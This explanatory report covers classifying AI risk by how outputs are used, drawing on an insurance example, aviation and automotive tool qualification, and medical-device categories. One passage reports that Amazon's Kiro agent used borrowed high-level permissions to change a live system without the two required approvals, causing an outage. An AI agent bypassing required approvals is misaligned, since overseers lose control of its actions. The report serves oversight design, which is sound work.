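# Classifying AI risk by how outputs are used rather than by what the model can do

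## What it means to classify AI by the use of its output

Use-based classification bases the oversight of an AI system on how its output is used. Someone may read the output as advice, approve it as a draft, or let it take effect without review. The other common approach classifies a system by what its underlying model can do. No single standard defines the use-based scheme. Versions of it exist in medicine, drug regulation, finance, engineering and data-protection law, under different names and with slightly different boundaries between categories.

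A hypothetical insurance office handles household claims using one language model (software that reads and writes text) rented from an outside vendor. When a claim for a flooded kitchen arrives, the model condenses the invoices, emails and surveyor's notes into a one-page summary, and a claims handler reads the summary and the file before deciding whether to pay. For other claims, the model writes the whole decision letter, which goes out once the handler signs it. No handler reviews claims under £200. The model compares the claim with the policy, and if they match, the payment system sends the money.

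All three uses involve the same model, with the same tendency to misread a policy exclusion. In the summary, the handler can still check a misread exclusion against the file. In the letter, the mistake has produced a refusal that awaits a signature, and in the small-claims queue it has already cost money.

These arrangements are the three use tiers. A use tier is the level of oversight a system gets because of how people use its output. The summary is an advisory output, which a person should weigh with other evidence before deciding. The letter is a drafted-then-reviewed output, a finished product or proposed action that takes effect once a person approves it. The payment is an automatic output because it takes effect without a person approving that instance. A manager's approval of the £200 rule doesn't count as approval of Tuesday's payment for a broken window.

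An output is still automatic if a person can object to it but doesn't have to approve it. For example, *Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for scoring the risk of AI systems in finance, has a level at which a human may intervene, but the action goes ahead after a timeout if no one does.

The same distinctions are also described in terms of loops. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which deals with AI-written software in regulated industries, uses "over the loop" for nearly the opposite role, a person who approves each release. Because usage varies, asking who has to act before the output takes effect is safer than relying on the label.

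The oversight each tier usually gets depends on who can still catch a mistake. With advisory output, the person making the decision can catch it, so the extra controls tend to be light. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, would let engineers use language models under ordinary quality management for low-stakes retrieval and documentation, provided a human checks that the results are plausible. Drafted-then-reviewed output gets an approver and a record of the checks. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, the system writes and tests code by itself, a human approves its release, and the organisation keeps the test results, security scans and approval. With automatic output, people work before and after the event instead, by setting limits, testing, monitoring and keeping some way to stop the system.

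It is less settled how strict those controls should be. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores systems on twelve dimensions, and a top score on any one of them puts a system in the highest risk tier, where the controls include validation by a third party. Full authority to execute transactions gets a top score, so the office's £80 payouts would fall in that tier despite the small sums. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* leaves low-impact work to an automated pipeline with monitoring, so by its logic the same payouts would get the lightest controls. A use tier records who stands between an output and its effect but not how bad the effect could be, and any workable scheme needs both.

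### Why use rather than capability

A capability tier is a level of safeguards based on what a model can do, regardless of its use. The safety frameworks of the large AI developers work roughly this way. The insurance office can do little with such a tier because it cannot retrain the vendor's model or remove a skill from it. But it can immediately disconnect the model from the payment system, lower the £200 limit, or require a second signature on refusals.

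In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable system can still run at low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They are writing for developers, but much of the choice falls to deployers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes deployers responsible for selecting the oversight modes that fit their setting. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, go further and argue that risk is not intrinsic to an AI system but arises from deploying it on a specific question. That is about right for a summary of a kitchen flood, but it seems too strong as a claim about every danger, since a model that can break into computer networks is a hazard to people well outside the deployer's organization.

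Insurance regulators already consider more than the final step in a decision. The model bulletin that US state regulators adopted in December 2023, NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), covers decisions "made or supported by" advanced computational technology, so it applies to both the handler's summary and the automatic payment. *The National Association of Insurance Commissioners Has Entered the AI Chat* (2023), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, summarises an earlier draft under which an insurer would weigh the nature of the decision, the possible harm to consumers and how far humans are involved. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2025), also includes human oversight in its proposed framework for insurers' AI.

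### Where the tiers come from

The idea is much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Many undersea jobs differ each time, which ruled out fixed automation, and no robot could do them alone, so the practical problem was how to divide the work between operator and computer. In related experiments, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt, run the routine with a button press, and take back control halfway through.

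Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. At slightly higher levels, the computer offers options or suggests one. At level five it carries out its chosen action if the person approves, at level six it gives the person time to stop the action, and at level ten it decides and acts without having to tell anyone. The use tiers simplify this scale. Advisory output falls below level five, output drafted for a person to review is at level five, and automatic output is above it.

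A single scale, though, doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine might take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The flooded-kitchen summary heavily automates the gathering and analysis but leaves the choice to the handler. The letter extends the automation to the choice, and the small-claims payment extends it to the act. On the 1978 scale the summary looks nearly harmless because the handler decides. It looks less harmless when the functions are separated, because the model has already determined which of the surveyor's notes the handler sees. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes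 human activity", and the handler's job changes in this way when they read one page instead of forty.

Newer schemes build on this work, some through the levels that the car industry uses for self-driving. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both influences. One of their twelve dimensions, "action authority", runs from read-only or advisory, through creating and modifying content, to executing transactions. This is close to the three use tiers but differs because a system can create content that nobody signs off, and Liu and colleagues score human approval under a separate dimension. Feng and colleagues have a level where the user is an "approver", but this is also only a loose match because the user approves only when the system gets stuck or reaches a consequential step, whereas the insurance handler signs every letter.

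Both of those schemes concern agents. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal over several steps, such as one that opens the claim file, emails the plumber for a missing invoice and queues the payment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out that most agents are not fully autonomous. Some stop to show a permission prompt, which is a request for a person's approval before one action. An agent may have no single use tier, because its report on the file may be advice, its email may wait for a person's approval, and its payment may go through without any. Whoever classifies the agent therefore has to classify each output separately.

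### Terms for what happens around an output

Influence is the weight an output carries in a decision compared with the other evidence. Consequence is how bad the result is if the decision is wrong. Kandikatla and Radeljić use the same two factors, but their definition of consequence also includes the probability of the harm and the chance of detecting the error in time. This report uses the narrower definition.

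How an output is used is easy to confuse with how much harm it could do. *Recursive Governance* has an impact score, from one to ten, that is meant to measure the greatest possible harm. Its benchmarks are one for pure retrieval, five for recommendations to a human with consequential authority, and ten for direct write access to a trading system or credit engine with no human confirmation. These benchmarks describe use as much as harm. Read literally, they put a recommendation to refuse someone a mortgage at five and an unattended trade worth a few pounds at ten.

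An output is load-bearing when changing it would usually change the decision, whatever its official status. If the handler would have refused the kitchen claim on a summary that mentioned an old leak, but pays it on a summary that leaves the leak out, the summary is load-bearing even though the office's form calls it "advisory". In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes the general pattern, in which a recruiter approves a hire from a shortlist, or a credit officer approves a loan from a risk score, after the system has already ranked the options and set the default. Bader argues from plausible cases and doesn't measure how often this happens, but his piece gives a good reason to look at what the system filtered as well as who signed.

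Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, is one way that decisions come to depend on AI advice. The concept has a long history in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts a 1999 study that found flight crews following automated recommendations they would not have made themselves.

Two rates describe what a reviewer does, and people often quote one when they need the other. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that a check stops. The override rate is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that people reject or change. Suppose the model drafts 100 letters and five are wrong. One handler changes ten letters, including one of the wrong ones, for an override rate of 10% and a catch rate of 20%. Another changes only the five wrong letters, for an override rate of 5% and a catch rate of 100%. An office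 that logs only overrides would probably conclude that the first handler is more careful.

### The assumption underneath

Classifying AI by the use of its output assumes that having a person between the output and its effect lowers the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human oversight the safeguard every regime relies on. The assumption is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that can be false in a given office.

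In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effective oversight in a testable way, by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A signature that prevents nothing therefore doesn't qualify. They say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do it. Making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means can create an illusion of control.

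Review could even make things worse. Suppose a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and the reviewer fixes a share *c* of those but spoils a share *s* of the outputs that were right. The share of wrong outputs is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s* with review and *e* without it, so review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. The fussy handler fixes one of the five wrong letters, but if two of the nine needless changes introduce a mistake, the office sends out six wrong letters instead of five. Better models make this condition harder to meet. When only one letter in a hundred is wrong, a handler who fixes every error still does net harm by spoiling slightly more than one in a hundred of the good ones. This calculation counts errors as equal, which they aren't, since catching one wrongful refusal may be worth several clumsy edits. Feng and colleagues similarly note that involving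 users can add errors if the material is too complex for them to follow.

The formula also misses an indirect effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Ben Green's 2022 argument that human oversight policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms". If an organisation uses a poor model in a decision because a human will check it, the reviewer starts from a higher *e* than the organisation would otherwise have tolerated. Agents add a problem of volume. The Singapore Consensus states that humans cannot approve every action as chains of action grow longer.

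The test is straightforward for the insurance office. Someone who knows the right answers compares a batch of the model's letters before and after the handler's changes, and counts how many wrong letters would have reached policyholders with and without those changes.

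## Tracing where each output goes

An output's use tier depends on what happens after the model produces it, and the same output often goes to several places. The person classifying it therefore needs a flow map, which lists everything that reads the output, what each reader does with it, and the effect at the end of each path.

Suppose the insurance office has its model give every claim a score from 0 to 100 for how clearly the policy covers the damage. It introduces the score to help handlers, who see it beside the claim file. Then the office adds the score to the letter-writing prompt, so a low score leads to a draft refusal that mentions "limited evidence of cover". Months later, the payments team wants a simpler test for small claims. It finds the score in the claims database and sets the payment system to pay any claim under £200 that scores 80 or more.

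### Drawing the map

The map begins at the column in the claims database where the model writes the score. The classifier lists every person, rule, database and other model that reads the column, and notes whether each one looks at the score, copies it, turns it into something else or acts on it.

Each path also needs a mark at the last point where someone could both notice an error and undo it. Some paths have no such point. If the bank can recall a mistaken payment only within a day, but the office samples its payments only at the end of the month, no one will notice the mistake in time to undo it.

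| What reads the score | What it does | Last point where someone could notice and undo an error | Use tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Reads it with the file, then decides | The handler's decision | Advisory |
| Letter-writing prompt | Turns a low score into a draft refusal | The handler's signature | Drafted then reviewed |
| Payment rule | Pays claims under £200 that score 80 or more | None | Automatic |

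The classifier then does the same for anything derived from the score. The refusal letter, for example, is read by the policyholder, the complaints team and perhaps a model that condenses the customer's history at the next claim. A branch ends when its effect is final or when it leads back to something already on the map. The classifier should record these loops. If the office later tunes the score on claims it has paid, the score influences which data it is trained on. Sculley, Holt and colleagues warn in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that this kind of feedback makes it hard to predict a model's behaviour before its release.

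A tier applies to an output in one path, so neither the claims model nor its score has a tier of its own. The best support for this approach is *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which coded 695 incidents from two public databases. What people could see, stop and undo depended on how the system was deployed as well as on the underlying model. All 12 of the paper's failure types occurred at both low and high autonomy. Incident databases mostly hold cases that reached the press, so they can't show how common these patterns are.

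One of those incidents shows why the map should be based on an agent's actual permissions rather than the written procedure. Amazon had given its Kiro agent a bug to fix. Using high-level permissions it had got from an engineer, the agent changed a live system without the two approvals Amazon required, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. A map based on the written procedure would have shown two reviewers on that path, even though the agent's credentials let it bypass them.

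### The strictest path governs what the paths share

The three paths keep separate tiers, but they share the scoring model, its instructions and the database column. Those shared parts need the controls of the strictest path, here the automatic one.

Suppose the handlers complain that the scores run low, and someone rewrites the instructions so that every score rises by five points. A handler sees a slightly higher score and can still read the file. But the payment system now pays every small claim that would have scored between 75 and 79 the week before, although nobody decided that it should. If the office had controlled the score only as advice, it would have had no reason to test how the change affected payments. Sculley and colleagues make the general point that even improving a signal can damage a system that uses it.

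Averaging the risk across paths would hide this, because a careful handler on one path can't check a claim that goes out unreviewed on another. The *AI Inherent Risk Scale (AIIRS)*, an outside contribution to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, applies the same logic. Under its "max-dominant" rule, lower-risk features of a task do not offset a single high-risk one. The scale covers people using generative AI for their own tasks and excludes agents, so it is useful here more as a parallel than as an authority.

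Under this rule, handlers now wait longer for improvements to their own screen because the score is also used for some £80 payouts. The office can avoid the delay by removing the score from the payment rule, or by giving the payment rule a frozen copy that is updated only after testing. Engineers have already addressed how separate that copy has to be.

### How aviation and carmakers rate software tools

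A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, is not installed on an aircraft, but it may introduce errors into the software that is. Safety engineers have therefore had to decide how much to trust the tools that write, translate and test their software, and they base that decision on each tool's place in the process.

In aviation, the main standard is DO-178C, which the FAA accepts in *AC 20-115D* as a means of compliance for airborne software. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool, which means gathering enough evidence to rely on it. According to Military Embedded Systems' *DO-178C brings modern technology to safety-critical software development*, qualification should give the team at least as much confidence as the process that the tool replaces or reduces.

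A tool needs qualification only if it removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the example of a compiler, which usually needs no qualification because later testing of the application verifies the compiler's output. In its other example, a tool that generates source code from diagrams for the most critical software needs the highest level of qualification if no one checks the code against the diagrams.

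DO-178C assigns that level with three criteria:

- Criterion 1 applies when the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 applies when the tool could only miss an error, but the team also uses its result as grounds to drop or reduce some other process.
- Criterion 3 applies when the tool could only miss an error and the team drops nothing else.

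Rapita Systems, which sells avionics testing tools, explains how the three criteria combine with the software's own criticality, from A (highest) to D, to set the tool qualification level (TQL). A criterion 1 tool needs TQL-1 for level A software, falling one step at a time to TQL-4 for level D. A criterion 2 tool needs TQL-4 for levels A and B and TQL-5 for C and D. A criterion 3 tool needs TQL-5 throughout. TQL-1 takes much more work than TQL-5, with 76 objectives compared with 14, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software.

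The difference between criteria 2 and 3 is the most useful part for AI. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the difference depends on the credit the team claims for the tool, not on the tool's functions. On level A software, the same code checker moves from TQL-5 to TQL-4 once the team relies on it to skip another check. The insurance office could easily do something similar, for instance by letting high-scoring claims skip a second reader. Customers would never see the score, but the rule belongs on the flow map because it removes a chance to catch an error.

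The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses two ratings. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* gives the definitions. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if there is an argument that the tool can neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection (TD) is TD1 for high confidence that something will prevent or detect a malfunction, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

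| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: no possible impact** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2: all other cases** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL2 and TCL3 require further qualification, but TCL1 does not. The wording puts the burden of proof on the team that wants lighter treatment, because a team with no argument or evidence ends up at TCL3.

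Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, in *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, describe how they did this for a large automotive project. They listed the tools, interviewed users to find each use, and asked whether a failure in that use could put a fault into the product or let one go undetected. For every use with an impact, they then listed the possible failures and looked for later steps that would catch them. In their small example, a program that compresses files for release could corrupt a file's contents, but another program would detect this by comparing the files before and after.

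Their software turns these judgements into a rating. For each failure it takes the best available check, and for each use it takes the failure with the worst result. If *TD*(*c*, *f*) is the rating of check *c* against failure *f*, with 1 the best and 3 the worst, the rating of a use is

max over *f* of [min over *c* of *TD*(*c*, *f*)].

The table then gives a confidence level for that use. Under the strictest-path rule, the tool as a whole gets the worst level of any of its uses.

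The small-claims payment shows why the formula uses the worst failure. The model might score the wrong customer's documents or misread an exclusion. An automatic comparison of claim numbers could catch the mix-up almost every time, so that failure gets TD1. Nothing catches a misread exclusion, so the payment path gets TD3 and the scoring model gets TCL3, however well the handlers do their work.

Wildmoser and colleagues' software also rejects any check that the data never reaches. A team can credit tool B with catching tool A's errors only if some of A's output flows to B. By the same test, the office can't count its most experienced handler as a safeguard on small claims that never appear on the handler's screen.

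Under both standards, a product's rating depends on how it is used. Siemens objects to advertising that a tool has "achieved" a confidence level, because the level describes the tool's function in a particular project. Even a slight difference between the certified workflow and the customer's own voids the certification, and Siemens rejects claims that a certificate covers all future versions. An AI vendor's "decision support" label deserves the same suspicion, because the vendor doesn't know about the payment rule.

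DO-330 also has an exception that resolves the question about the frozen copy. Pothon explains that functions of one tool may have different levels if a protection mechanism keeps the output of the lower-rated functions from affecting the others. For the office, this would mean a separate score for payments, with its own instructions, version and database column, so that a change made for handlers can't affect the payment rule. Separation works less well for checking, because if a second copy of the vendor's model reviews the first copy's scores, both may misread the same exclusion. Under DO-330's guidance on verifying one tool with another, teams should avoid this kind of shared error.

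The precedent doesn't transfer perfectly. Siemens calls the detection rating subjective even for chip-design tools, and a language model's possible failures are harder to list than a compression program's. But the car standard improves on the use tiers in one respect, because its rating depends on whether errors are caught and a signature alone doesn't count. If a handler signs every letter unread, the path stays in the drafted-then-reviewed tier but would rate TD3 under the car standard.

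### What makes outputs hard to trace

A score in a database column is easy to trace because the column has a name and the database can log who reads it. Text is harder to trace because people and models reword it. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that monitors an agent's session and estimates where each sentence of its output came from. Of 71 sentences from a model's answers to ten Chinese web questions, 69 scored below the usual threshold for a match on one standard text-matching measure, and 67 did on another. The paper's own method compares meaning, and it identified the right kind of source (the user's request, a web page or the model's own knowledge) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote the answer.

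That is easier than finding which claim score lies behind a phrase in a letter, and it requires a record of the session. A sentence that a handler pastes into an email leaves no such record. Otten and colleagues add that when nobody can tell human from machine text, authorship and accountability become hard to track. The office does better to record the link when the handler copies the text, by storing the score's identifier and the model version with each letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the full record "decision–action lineage", which runs from the source through retrieval, inference and memory to the decision and the action that follows.

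**Stored summaries** cause a different problem because they lose information. Hou and colleagues cite an incident in which an assistant with mailbox access deleted business emails after its software condensed the conversation and dropped the instruction "do not delete". *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the result of repeated summarizing as a "sanitized, generic version of history" and recommends also keeping the raw records.

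A summary can also remain after the error that produced it is corrected. Suppose a wrong score leads an agent to note that a customer "tends to claim for excluded damage". Correcting the score leaves the note in place, and the note may affect the next claim's score. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a version of this called error reproduction, in which a faulty stored lesson shapes what an agent does and the agent then draws the same lesson from the record of its actions. Deleting the original lesson doesn't remove the later ones. Their direct evidence is an association between earlier and later lessons, which is suggestive at best. They also tested three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, and agents working from raw records beat agents working from stored lessons in seven of nine comparisons, though some of the gaps were small.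 On the flow map, a stored summary is therefore a new output with its own readers, and undoing an error means finding the summaries made from it.

**Agents that read other agents' output** can turn a checkable error into one that looks like sound analysis. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong numbers in a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, analysed them, wrote a report and reviewed it. In the paper's example, a false cost figure for Boeing becomes a percentage increase, then a sentence in the report about "significant cost headwinds". The reviewing agent, which has not seen the filings, then approves the report. GPT-4o, also without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors right after the first agent's step and 50.9% in the final report.

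Singh and Pawar then tested where to place an automatic check that compares outputs with the true figures. With no check, 60.7% of the errors survived to the end. With one check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with a check at every handoff, 16.2%. They conclude that timing matters more than whether anyone checks at all, but the comparison was uneven because the handoff checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the end check could only flag errors. A similar checker in their first experiment still recognised 67.1% of the planted errors in the final report, so an end check that could send reports back would probably have done much better. The models were also old by late 2026. Their finding that the check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors, while they were still plain numbers, does hold up. The best place for a check may therefore be several steps before the last possible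 one.

Agents don't always pass on the errors they receive. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes cases where the receiving agent passes on an error, corrects it, or overrides a correct answer. Because an agent added as a reviewer can override correct answers, it needs its own entry on the map as a source of errors.

Handoffs can lose information about uncertainty as well as facts. A claim might score 80 because the policy plainly covers it, or because an exclusion has two plausible readings, and the payment rule receives the same number either way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an uncertain decision comes to look reliable once it is passed on as a tidy field or a complete command. In the paper's experiments, passing along a signal of uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every receiving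 model tested. The map should therefore record whether any warning attached to an output reaches the next reader.

The hardest systems to trace are the ones the owner doesn't know about. Sculley and colleagues, all then at Google, use the term "undeclared consumers" for such systems, which take a model's output from a shared file or log and use it as an input. They expect this wherever nothing prevents it, because engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is most convenient, as the payments team in the example did. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists the problem and attributes it to undocumented and unmanaged interfaces.

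Interviews won't find such readers, because the people interviewed don't know about them either. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, so that a system has to request the output before it can read it. The insurance office would close the score column to everything by default, then reopen it one reader at a time and add each reader to the map, which also makes it easier to watch for new ones later. Access controls won't stop a handler from typing scores into a private spreadsheet that a colleague uses to decide which customers to call first. When the office discovers a reader like that and can't yet establish what happens next, it can sensibly follow the default in ISO 26262 and assume that nothing further along will catch the error.

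## Assigning a tier from influence and consequence

A flow map shows where an output goes but not how strictly to control it. An insurance summary and a brain scan report can follow the same path, ending with a professional who reads the output and makes a decision. To tell them apart, a classifier has to rate how much the output influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.

The tier depends on influence and consequence because both affect the expected harm from each use. That harm is roughly *p* × *q* × *h*, where *p* is the chance that an output is wrong, *q* is the chance that a wrong output changes the decision, and *h* is the harm that follows. Influence is a stand-in for *q*, and consequence is *h*. Suppose the insurance model misreads 2% of claim files, the handler follows half of those misreadings, and each wrongful refusal costs a policyholder £3,000. The expected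 harm is £30 a claim. If the handler checks the file properly and follows only one misreading in ten, it falls to £6. Most schemes leave *p* to later testing because it is hard to estimate before anyone has used the system.

### The medical device table

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published the best-known version of this approach in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). It covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and isn't part of a hardware device. In *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains that its categories depend on how people use the output in healthcare decisions.

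The manufacturer starts by writing a statement of intended use, which has to place the software in one of three groups:

- **Treat or diagnose:** the output leads to immediate or near-term action, either by diagnosing or detecting a disease or by controlling something that delivers therapy.
- **Drive clinical management:** the output guides the next test or treatment, for instance by helping a doctor reach a diagnosis or by sorting patients by urgency.
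- **Inform clinical management:** the output sets out options or gathers information, and doesn't trigger any immediate or near-term action.

The statement also rates the patient's situation. In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. In a serious one, mistakes could lead to unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or to irreversible harm in the long run, but minutes don't usually matter. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and need only minor treatment. The two ratings together give the category, with IV the highest:

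| Patient's situation | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-serious** | I | I | II |
| **Serious** | I | II | III |
| **Critical** | II | III | IV |

IMDRF puts software that reads stroke scans in category IV, because doctors must quickly tell a blocked blood vessel from a bleeding one before treating it. Software that plans radiotherapy for a tumour is in category III, and software that helps a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat is in category II. Software that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I.

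The columns don't match the three use tiers. The stroke result is advisory, because a doctor reads it before treating the patient, yet it gets the highest category. If all advisory outputs got light controls, the controls on this one would be far too weak.

If the table's rows are numbered from 1 (non-serious) to 3 (critical) and its columns from 1 (inform) to 3 (treat or diagnose), the category is the row number plus the column number minus 2, with a minimum of 1. One step of influence therefore counts as much as one step of severity, and software that diagnoses a non-serious condition falls in the same category as software that only informs care in a critical one. Adding levels approximates *q* × *h* only if each step, on either scale, multiplies the risk by about the same amount. IMDRF gives no evidence that this holds, and presents the categories only as relative to one another.

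The severity rows also partly reflect influence. IMDRF's definition of a critical situation includes time pressure that could stop the user from reflecting on the output. Software also counts as critical if lay people use it in a serious situation without professional support. Without a professional, a mistake may go unnoticed, even though the disease is no worse. The adjustment is sensible, but an organisation that copies the table can't treat its influence and severity ratings as independent.

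### One triage score in three categories

Suppose a hospital buys software that gives every patient arriving in its emergency department a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score appears on the patient's chart beside the pulse and temperature. Nurses decide whom to treat first using the hospital's existing protocol, and the vendor describes the score as background information. Sepsis is a critical condition and the score only informs care, so the software falls in category II.

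During a busy winter, a manager starts sorting the waiting list by score. Patients who score above 70 now get blood tests and see a doctor first. IMDRF lists triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, under driving clinical management, so the score moves to category III. The software and its accuracy haven't changed, but a falsely low score, which used to be one number among several on a chart, now puts the patient at the back of the queue.

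If the hospital later gives antibiotics to everyone above 90 without waiting for a doctor's diagnosis, the score belongs in category IV. For a serious condition, the same three uses would fall in categories I, II and III. For a non-serious one, they would fall in I, I and II, so moving from informing to driving would not change the category.

Even the first rating was lenient, because an output that informs care isn't supposed to trigger near-term action, and most of what is on an emergency department chart affects care within the next hour. A vendor that wants a lower category has a reason to call its score background information.

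The official category may also never change. IMDRF bases it on the manufacturer's statement and asks for a new assessment when a software change alters that statement. Here, the hospital changed the waiting list and the vendor changed nothing, so the score is still in category II on paper. IMDRF warns that users may come to rely too heavily on the software over time. It lists users' reliance on the output and their ability to spot an error among the things that affect patient safety, but neither is a separate factor in the rating.

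### What changed in 2025

IMDRF's newer document, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), leaves the table unchanged and states that it supplements the 2014 framework. EFPIA (2024), the European drug industry's trade body, had told IMDRF that some people took the draft as a replacement for the four categories, and asked for a clarification. The final document also covers software inside hardware devices and gives manufacturers a much longer list of features to describe, but it doesn't assign categories.

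The most useful addition is a scale of autonomy. A non-autonomous output helps a user decide. A supervised output affects care without the user's approval, but the user can intervene. An autonomous output affects care with no user involved, and a conditionally autonomous output affects care this way only for certain results.

IMDRF's main worked example is conditionally autonomous. The software searches health records for signs of prediabetes and shows clinicians the patients who score above a threshold. Clinicians review every flagged patient but never hear about the others. Under the use tiers, the software gives advice about the flagged patients and automatically decides to do nothing about the rest. IMDRF acknowledges that a missed patient could come to harm much later, but it considers the risk fairly low because prediabetes progresses slowly and routine care gives doctors other chances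 to find it. Patients with low scores in the sepsis queue are in a similar position, except that they may come to harm within hours rather than years.

The 2025 document also calls for manufacturers to describe how late in the process an output arrives, and whether it adds to current practice or replaces part of it. If someone at the hospital recorded these details, they would show the change in the triage queue. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices when their intended contexts of use differ. But the manufacturer's description covers only intended uses, so it still leaves out the manager's waiting list.

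IMDRF says that experts have no agreed method for estimating how often software fails, and suggests assuming that it will. In the arithmetic above, this means setting *p* to 1 and rating *q* × *h*. A vendor then can't get a lower tier by advertising 99% accuracy, but a good model and a poor one get the same rating, so testing has to reveal the difference. IMDRF also recommends categorising the software before counting any safety controls. It doesn't insist on a single correct category for each device, because jurisdictions differ in their laws and their views of risk.

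### Influence as something a company can lower

Engineers who use computer simulations of medical devices face much the same problem as AI users, since a simulation may be the only evidence for a decision or one piece among many. V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), rates the simulation's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision. Together, these ratings make up the model risk, which determines how much evidence the engineer needs that the simulation is sound. The influence falls if laboratory tests of the device also support the decision.

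The FDA adopted this approach in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The draft covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the model risk and plans how to show that the output is credible for that role. After carrying out the plan, it documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

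The draft's clinical example concerns a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's output alone would determine who leaves, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction far from help, so the consequence is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

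In the manufacturing example, a model inspects images of vials to check that each holds the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could be dangerous. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch before release. This second source of evidence reduces the model's influence and lowers the model risk to medium.

A company can therefore change how much influence a model has. If the model turns out to be inadequate, the draft's options include adding other evidence to reduce its influence, testing it more rigorously, adding controls or abandoning the use. The hospital could reduce the score's influence by having a nurse examine every patient before looking at the score, but only if the nurse's assessment really affects the decision. Similarly, a forty-page claim file doesn't reduce the influence of its one-page summary if nobody opens the file.

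The FDA took comments on the draft until April 2025. It marks its drafts as not for implementation, and even its final guidance is normally non-binding. The method has no fixed table like IMDRF's. Instead, the company proposes a rating and explains it, and the FDA can disagree. This suits a regulator reviewing one drug application but would be slow for a hospital with hundreds of outputs to classify.

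### Singapore's reliance rating

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *Singapore* that each financial institution would set its own method for rating its AI, covering at least impact, complexity and reliance. The institution would rate the risk twice, before and after applying controls.

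The proposal grew out of MAS's 2024 review of AI at major banks, according to the agency's announcement on Mondo Visione. Reliance is the closest of the three to a use tier. It takes account of how much autonomy the bank gives the AI and how far humans are involved, according to a Mondaq summary of MAS's earlier advice to banks. Complexity partly accounts for the missing *p*. A short list of rules and a language model could both pay small claims unsupervised, but people can read the rules and predict most of their mistakes.

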